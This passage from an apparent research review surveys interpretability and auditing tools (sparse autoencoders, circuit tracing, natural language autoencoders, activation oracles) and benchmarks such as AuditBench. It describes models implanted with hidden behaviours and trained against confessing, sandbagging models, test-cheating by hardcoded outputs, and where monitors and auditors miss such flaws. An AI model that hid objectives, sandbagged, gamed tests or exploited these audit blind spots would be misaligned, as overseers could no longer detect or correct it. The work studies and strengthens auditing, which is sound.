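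*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about causal abstraction, the theory behind the algorithm strategy. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and count how often the two give the same answer. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice rotate the activations, but the theory also allows non-linear ones.

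Sutter and colleagues proved that, without it, any algorithm that solves a task will match any network that solves the same task. Their proof makes a few assumptions that they consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must retain all the information about the input and still be able to lead to any output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

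Their experiments went further than the theorem by finding a match even in networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on a version of the Mary and John task, using an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a complex map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. A high score is therefore not evidence about the network when the map is powerful enough to supply the missing computation.

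An untrained model is therefore a useful control, much like scrambling a trained model's weights. Linear maps usually pass this control, but restricting the search to them assumes that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search could miss a mechanism that uses one of these concepts. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

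They also point out that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is sensible, but the team's scores already came from held-out examples of the same kind.

### Three accounts of one kind of network

Research on one small task shows how an explanation can satisfy the researchers who found it and still need replacing. In this task, a neural network has to combine two elements of a mathematical group. For example, it receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. The network should be easy to explain because it has a single hidden layer and researchers can list every possible input.

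In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded from four lines of evidence that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Later that year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) proposed a different mechanism for the same kind of network. On their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into subsets called cosets, such as all those that move a given object to a given place, and the network uses these subsets to narrow down the answer. They checked this account with causal interventions, but urged other researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until thoroughly tested.

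Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found structure that both accounts had missed (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024). The earlier teams had correctly described properties of individual neurons but not established how the neurons combine to produce an answer. The new team also repeated the coset interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The successful interventions therefore gave the coset account little support, although failed ones could have refuted it.

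The team used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a proof. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network, calculates how far the real network can depart from it, and derives a minimum accuracy that the real network is guaranteed to reach. Trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements would establish the accuracy without an explanation, so a good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy in less time.

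The coset account yielded no guarantee for any of the 100 networks the team trained. The new account yielded a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, and computing it was about three times faster than trying every pair. It yielded no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these worked differently from what the account described.

An explanation can be correct even if the proof built from it fails, because the translation into a proof may be too pessimistic, and the coset account was partly correct. But after three attempts by different teams, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues claim to understand only about half of these very small networks. They could measure this shortfall by comparing each guarantee with the network's exact accuracy. Auditors of a frontier model cannot make this comparison, because they cannot try every input to calculate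 the model's exact accuracy.

### Features in a model that has learned nothing

SAEs raise a related difficulty because people usually judge a feature by whether the texts that activate it have something in common. This method can mislead even for single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that the texts that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets.

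An untrained model again provides a control. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some popular saliency maps, which supposedly highlight the parts of an image a classifier relied on, looked much the same whether or not the classifier had been trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied this control to language models. They trained SAEs on the activations of models with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models.

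An untrained model has no learned concepts, but its activations still depend on the text. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights, the type of network behind most language models once trained, almost certainly retains all the information about its input. An SAE can therefore pick up patterns in the text itself. A feature that responds to legal phrases may fit its label well without being evidence that the model has learned anything about law.

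*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar control in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and their analysis showed brain activity when they did not correct for the large number of measurements.

Features of a trained model may still be real, but these results mean that a sensible label counts as evidence of learning only if the same procedure gives clearly worse results on an untrained copy. Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise the SAE's directions. If the random directions do as well on the task that matters, training the SAE has added little. Both controls are straightforward, so researchers can screen out SAE findings that fail them before they reach an auditor's report.

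Whether the model uses a feature is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by removing the feature. Munigety (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small for the Mary and John task and found features that responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features lowered the log-odds for the right name by about 0.7, from an average of about 3.7, so the features had some influence. But when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still answered 98 per cent of the prompts correctly. More selective features tended to have less influence on the answer (correlation −0.56).

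Part of the reason may be that the fifteen features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, while the full SAE accounted for 99.7 per cent. Most of the information lay in features a person would not have picked out as relevant to the task. The fifteen features' influence on the answer also fell considerably in tests with changed wording, unfamiliar names and other new content, even where they still responded as before.

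This result comes from one small model and one SAE, but it supports the worry that audits examining only features with suspicious labels may miss other features the model relies on.

### What a substitute model leaves out

In circuit tracing, researchers often study a simplified substitute for the model. Barez and colleagues warn that even if the substitute's outputs match the original model's, it may contain a circuit that the original lacks or omit one that the original has. Researchers can catch a spurious circuit by intervening on the original and seeing that the predicted effect does not occur, but when the substitute omits a circuit, they have no prediction about that circuit to test.

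Suppose a model approves any request that satisfies a rule or contains a secret code. Among 1,000 sample requests, three contain the code and break the rule. A substitute that had learned only the rule would agree with the original on the other 997, or 99.7 per cent. If no sample contained the code, the two would agree on every sample. Researchers could map this substitute completely and correctly without learning that the code existed.

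Real substitutes are much less exact. One prominent kind, the cross-layer transcoder, uses sparse features to reproduce the outputs of a model's neuron blocks, and each feature can contribute to several layers. Barez and colleagues report an experiment on a fairly small 18-layer model. When the features fully replaced the original activations, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

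To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore correct the substitute so that it matches the original exactly. At each layer, they add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy some scaling factors from the original, along with its attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. The exact match depends partly on pieces that nobody has explained, and a mechanism that the features do not capture could be in the unlabeled error terms.

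A trace that holds attention patterns fixed could also miss a mechanism that works by redirecting attention. When GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John, for example, the heads that signal the repeated name work by changing which name later heads attend to. The trace could show the model copying "Mary" without showing why it attended to Mary rather than John.

Barez and colleagues add that substitutes tend to be less faithful on complex reasoning and arithmetic than on factual recall, and that researchers have not adequately tested them on text unlike their training data. Both problems are serious for safety work, because a hidden objective might well involve complex reasoning or appear only in unusual situations.

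Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions to compare the substitute's internal steps with the original's, and training the substitute to match those steps as well as the outputs. These comparisons would still need a map between the two networks, so they would face the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues identified, and an overly flexible map could make a poor substitute look faithful. Barez and colleagues also propose research towards a mathematical limit on how far the two computations can differ when the substitute reproduces the original with a given accuracy. If the limit were tight enough, researchers could begin to argue that a circuit missing from the substitute is also missing from the original.

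## When a tool describes activations in plain language

Interpreting a patch, a feature or a circuit takes expertise. An activation verbaliser appears to remove that need because it describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic developed one kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), and has used it to audit its Claude models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the NLA works and reports that its descriptions contain many false statements. Other researchers have since measured how many there are and begun to work out why training does not remove them.

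### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and estimates the original activation. Anthropic describes this as a round trip and scores it by how closely the estimate resembles the original.

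Write h for the activation, z for the text and AR(z) for the reconstruction. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average (E) covers many activations and the different texts that the verbaliser might write for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to the same length, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

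FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ regardless of the text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the text. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions like those with the smallest reconstruction errors.

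At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of each one, and trained both parts on pairs of activations and guesses. This warm start typically brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

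### Why the score does not require truth

The text affects the loss only through the reconstruction. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "Paris" for every activation about Berlin and "Berlin" for every activation about Paris. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the pair would score as well as one that used the right names. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it make such a code less likely, but the reconstruction error does not rule it out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concludes that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, which even a false description can. The paper compares this to human introspection, where psychologists have documented that people's accounts of their own thinking can diverge from the process that governs their behaviour.

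Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions pass information to the reconstructor through a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This rules out a private code as the explanation for a high score, but a description with a high score can still be false.

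### Correct themes and invented details

Confabulation is researchers' term for inventing false details that fit the context. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 named a royal chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this pattern was typical. Claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims usually had some connection to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

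The team also ran the verbaliser on each text's last ten tokens and found that claims which recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. In practice, they read descriptions for their themes and give a specific claim more weight when it recurs across nearby tokens. This rule is sensible, but neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbaliser reads them all, so it can also repeat an error across several positions.

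As the team points out, these checks cover only claims about the text, which auditors already have. Auditors want to know what the model believed or intended, and nobody can look that up.

Researchers can test some of those claims by changing the model's activations. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the verbaliser's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with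 the one reconstructed from the edited text, the rhyme did not change.

The steering test could have refuted the claim about the rabbit, so its success is evidence for that claim, but not for the rest of the description, which also mentioned a white jacket and painting in the summer. Steering can also change a model's output through a direction the model doesn't normally use. A second test partly addresses the objection that the edit simply promoted the word "mouse". The model had learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The model was then more likely to give the odd number the user had requested than it was after steering in a random direction.

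### Starting from false descriptions

Because the warm start consists of Claude's guesses, the finished tool might depend on how good those guesses are. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this in an experiment cited in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions to Claude. For one NLA, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

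After training, another Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and scored each claim for truth. Zhang and Turner call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, whether or not a reader would find it convincing.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

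The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction but made the descriptions less accurate.

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. First, a few correct words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

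Other versions of the experiment had more encouraging results. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but the sentence disappeared from its descriptions within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses, which should have been harder to remove. By the end of training, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

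Both sets of results make sense if training removes words that do not help the reconstructor. The sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, so it took up part of a limited length without conveying anything about any of them. A false statement that changes with the activation can convey information about it, so it can remain after training.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Descriptions of larger models may be much better. Zhang and Turner put the share of plausible claims for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA at 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. That NLA's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of the tool in the experiment, even though its descriptions were more truthful.

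### Useful descriptions full of false claims

Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model compare each claim in the NLAs' descriptions with the text the target model had read. The text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims, depending on the NLA.

The descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, the same language model could identify properties of the text such as its topic or tense about 79 to 86 per cent of the time. It could also pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

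One of their examples suggests how false statements can be useful. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the passage is about someone's real name, and two resemble the surname. A reconstructor could use such a clue, but an auditor who took the description literally would look for the wrong person.

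The share of unsupported claims can differ from the rate of errors about the model's internal state. The judge could mark a claim as unsupported even if it correctly named a word that the target model expected to write next, because the word had not yet appeared in the text.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that an index combining unsupported claims with writing faults, such as contradictions, rose with the FVE (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers score the claims. Neither team found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

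### Recognising an activation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the score favours a correct description over a nearly identical false one. The reconstructor of a released NLA turned each description into an activation, and the description whose activation was closer to the real one scored higher. This is a generous test, because a human auditor could not make that comparison.

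When the rivals were descriptions of other conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model alter a single claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. The original beat these altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval, based on 35 conversations, ran from 47 to 73 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance.

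The reason is that a single claim has little effect on the reconstruction. Falsifying a claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Training would therefore barely penalise a verbaliser for getting a fact wrong, and presumably would not penalise it much for leaving the fact out.

The 60.2 per cent figure needs caution because Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model had no support in the text. If many of the original claims were false, the reconstructor was often comparing two false claims, and even a judge that could recognise the truth would be expected to score near chance. The very small effect on the reconstruction does not depend on Denamganaï's assumption.

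### What the activations add to the transcript

Auditors can read the text themselves, so a description of it is of little use to them, and a fairer measure of an NLA is what it adds. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With nearly every phrasing of the question, the model did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, because the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not report.

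Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions. But the auditor has no stronger model to use when the target is the strongest one available.

Results were less encouraging for questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* found that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing, who cite this finding, suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, better training of the verbaliser would not help, and auditors would have to edit the prompt and observe what the model does.

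### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Anthropic reports that its oracles did well on several auditing tasks. To build one, researchers usually take a copy of the target model and train a small set of additional weights on about a million examples with known answers. When the oracle is in use, they add a rescaled version of the target's activation h to the oracle's own activation r:

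r′ = r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

The strength s is normally 1, so the added vector has the direction of h and the size of r. The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

Training an oracle has an advantage over training by reconstruction alone because it penalises wrong answers. However, researchers can only train an oracle on questions they can already answer, and auditors need answers to other questions. A question can also lead an oracle to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles why a model had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently gave an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Simply rewording the questions raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent.

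An auditor could tolerate wrong answers if the oracle indicated which ones to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on models trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it. The study compared several ways to measure four oracles' confidence. A measure is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. It should also assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, as the last column shows for three of the methods.

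| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers, across four oracles | Chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| Probabilities for twenty listed words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave its confidence as 100 for almost every answer, though only 22 per cent were right, and another gave higher confidence on average to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Agreement among repeated answers was much more informative. In one case, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave 100 per cent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer, but the agreement rate was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

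The best method requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective does not have. Without one, Torrielli and colleagues suggest that auditors rank the answers by agreement or by the probability the oracle assigns to them, and check the most confident ones by hand. This is good advice for following up alarms, but ranking an oracle's answers does not show how often they omit a secret.

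Their own results show that such omissions are common. Most wrong answers named none of the twenty candidate words. The oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password", or wrote nothing. When the team made the oracle choose from the list in those cases, it picked the right word between a third and a half of the time, which suggests that in many of those cases the information had reached the oracle but its free-text answer left it out.

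### An oracle that learns what to leave out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's activations can make it worse at reading that model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained an oracle on the activations of each version. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

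The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the reverse held for the "moon" oracle. A probe could still detect the missed word inside the oracle at well above chance, so the oracle had received the information but failed to report it. Removing the oracle's training from some of its middle layers partly restored the answer.

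A secret that is present throughout training may not help the oracle answer the training questions, so the oracle could learn to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva do not establish this explanation, but it would be a serious concern for auditing, because a hidden objective might also be present throughout the training data. An oracle tailored to a suspect model, which a developer might reasonably trust most, could then be the least likely to report the objective.

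The evidence so far comes from one small model and five words, and the effect was weaker in models that refused outright to discuss their secret. A developer can guard against this effect by also using an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model and comparing the two oracles' answers.

### Proposed fixes

The most direct remedy is to reward the tool for true statements. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, but the tool lost some sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made them harder to contradict.

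Another problem with this fix is that the judge can check only claims about the text. If only those claims become reliable, readers will have more reason to trust the description as a whole, but no more reason to trust its claims about the model's intentions, which are the ones they care about.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Ordinary training does not reward information that narrows down the possible activations without moving their average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right cancel out, so the average is still zero. For activations of length 1, the lowest error a single guess can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description, so the error here is 2 with or without the description.

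The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the reconstructor can now use the description to tell which is correct, and the verbaliser is rewarded for supplying that information. The descriptions remained about as useful as before, while the share of unsupported claims fell on all three open models tested, from 84 to 72 per cent on Qwen, from 78 to 61 per cent on Gemma and from 81 to 73 per cent on Apertus. This is a real improvement, but readers should still expect most claims to lack support in the text.

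In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference in activations between models with a secret word and their original versions. They recovered the word for most of the models, and training the NLAs further on such differences improved the results on models not included in that training. The approach suits developers, who usually have earlier versions of a model to compare with, but it would not reveal a flaw that both versions share.

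*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the target model so that a newly trained probe can check what a description claims about an activation. The method tests faithfulness one claim at a time, which is closer to what an auditor needs than a single score for the whole description. But developers would have to alter the model they want to audit.

Developers also need a way to tell when a verbaliser has had enough training. Bazzani and Mossing found that all the abilities they tracked improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Some then declined, including the ability to reveal when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. A developer who chose the version with the highest FVE could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

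### Fluent text and false assurance

A specialist usually has to explain a list of SAE features or a circuit diagram, and can add the caveats while doing so. An executive or a regulator can understand a verbaliser's output, such as "the model is checking the code for errors", without help, and may never learn that most claims from some of these tools are unsupported.

A plain-language description also gives no indication of how often the tool would write the same thing about a model that was planning sabotage. A probe's developers, by contrast, can report how often it misses its target on labelled examples. These tools are least accurate about specific details, which are also what make a description convincing.

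Plain-language descriptions are useful partly because they are easy to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. An invented detail wastes some of their time, but if no description is worrying, they have no hypothesis to check.

The descriptions can miss a worrying state for many reasons. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens, and auditors have to sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A high FVE does not rule out either problem, since a single important fact may barely affect the reconstruction.

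The descriptions clearly omitted information in a test of whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated. The test sampled fifty tokens from each response and counted the responses in which any description mentioned an evaluation. In one scenario, which tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness of the test less often than the model's written responses did. Sampling explains part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's explicit statements did not mention the evaluation.

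## Hidden objectives that audits miss

Model organisms let researchers count how often auditors miss a hidden objective, with and without a given tool. AuditBench has 56 model organisms, enough to compare tools across many kinds of flaw. Even with the best tool, the auditor missed the flaw 42 per cent of the time.

### How AuditBench implants and hides a flaw

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

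The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents, which describe evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour but contain no demonstrations of it. The model then shows the behaviour when its instructions say that it is PRISM-4.

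A further round of training discouraged confession, using either supervised fine-tuning or a more effective method called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). The benchmark has 56 models, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession. When they released the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this round, document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9 per cent. KTO cut both figures to about 2 per cent or less.

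### What each tool added

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The team tested it with conversation alone and with each of twelve additional tools, running each setup sixteen times per model for a total of 11,648 audits. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses correctly identified the behaviour.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Successful audits, all 56 models |
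|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last of these are black-box tools. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question, and in another tool, it writes what a user might say next. Both can draw out material from training that the target would not reveal as an assistant. Agents gained nothing from these tools when they had to write the inputs themselves. They did much better when a helper model wrote as many as a hundred varied inputs, ran them and returned the results.

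The five white-box tools helped on some models and hindered on others. The tools were SAE features, an activation oracle, the logit lens (which shows the words a middle layer would predict), steering towards honesty and steering towards confession. On document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against confession, the success rate averaged 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool, compared with 40.2 per cent with conversation alone. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6 per cent on the same models.

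White-box tools made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same training against confession. On KTO-trained models, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group of models.

The way the researchers had made a model therefore greatly affected how often audits succeeded. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits in the easiest group and 22.2 per cent in the hardest, which consisted of the transcript-trained models with KTO. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested interpretability tools only on the easiest group might then use them on models where they make audits less likely to succeed.

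An internal tool could still help in individual cases. One document-trained model expresses scepticism about regulating AI when a user brings up specific legislation. Agents that could only converse with the model identified this bias in 1 of 16 audits, while agents that also had SAE features identified it in 8. The features active on generic questions had labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agents asked about AI policy until the bias became apparent. The agents based their conclusion on the model's answers, so the labels did not have to be faithful. The activation oracle led to 14 successes, and two of the black-box tools with a helper led to 15 each.

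No white-box tool helped agents audit the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. These tools mostly read activations on fifty generic questions, and a behaviour that depends on who the user is may not show up in those activations. When agents instead had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version.

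### From a clue to a correct guess

The team also tested each tool's output without an agent. A language model read the output and either tried to name the behaviour or was told it and judged whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the audits, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations.

Agents often underused a good tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered the plain version of text completion, they never called it. The version with a helper reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15 per cent of the time.

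A tool could also distract agents from more productive questions. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only converse with it. In half of these audits, the agents asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. With the summaries, agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found a bias about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering misled agents because steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

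Finally, agents had to work out what a clue meant. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. One of the SAE features on this model was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The clue was relevant, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A judge who already knows the behaviour can recognise such a clue much more easily than an auditor can infer the behaviour from it.

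A tool may produce useful evidence about nine in ten flawed models while the auditors using it identify the flaws in far fewer. Developers reporting a tool's reliability should therefore include how often auditors using it identify the flaws, because that is the relevant figure when an audit finds nothing. The gap between the two rates may be partly due to the limits of Haiku 4.5, and stronger agents may narrow it.

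### Why these rates are not the sensitivity of a release audit

AuditBench's success rates measure how often the auditing agent identifies a planted behaviour when it has been told that one exists, so they are not sensitivities. Auditors of a new model have to decide whether it has a flaw at all. The agent would submit ten guesses even about a sound model, and the benchmark includes no sound models, so we cannot measure the agent's false-alarm rate. Without that rate, we cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean audit should lower concern.

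The agent also doesn't have to identify which of its ten guesses is right, because a classifier that is given the answer checks them all. After sixteen audits of a real model, auditors would have to test up to 160 guesses themselves.

Repeating an audit is less useful than the average success rate of 35.5 per cent suggests. That average combines flaws that agents limited to conversation nearly always found with flaws they nearly always missed. They found the animal welfare bias in 60 of 64 audits, but the anti-regulation bias in only 1 of 16 audits of one model. Extra audits would mostly find the same flaws again.

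In other respects, AuditBench may understate what a release audit can do. Its agent is fairly weak, works within a small budget and has only one additional tool at a time. A more elaborate auditing agent that Anthropic tested in 2025 solved a different auditing game in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixated on early hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

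*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from sound ones. A sandbagging model conceals its true abilities, which could make a dangerous model look harmless in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes.

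The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers but missed the other, and they wrongly flagged all three sound models. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the harmless habits also triggered them, and the auditors could not tell true detections from false ones. The outcome was much worse than in the five-model test of Anthropic's audit, where the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves.

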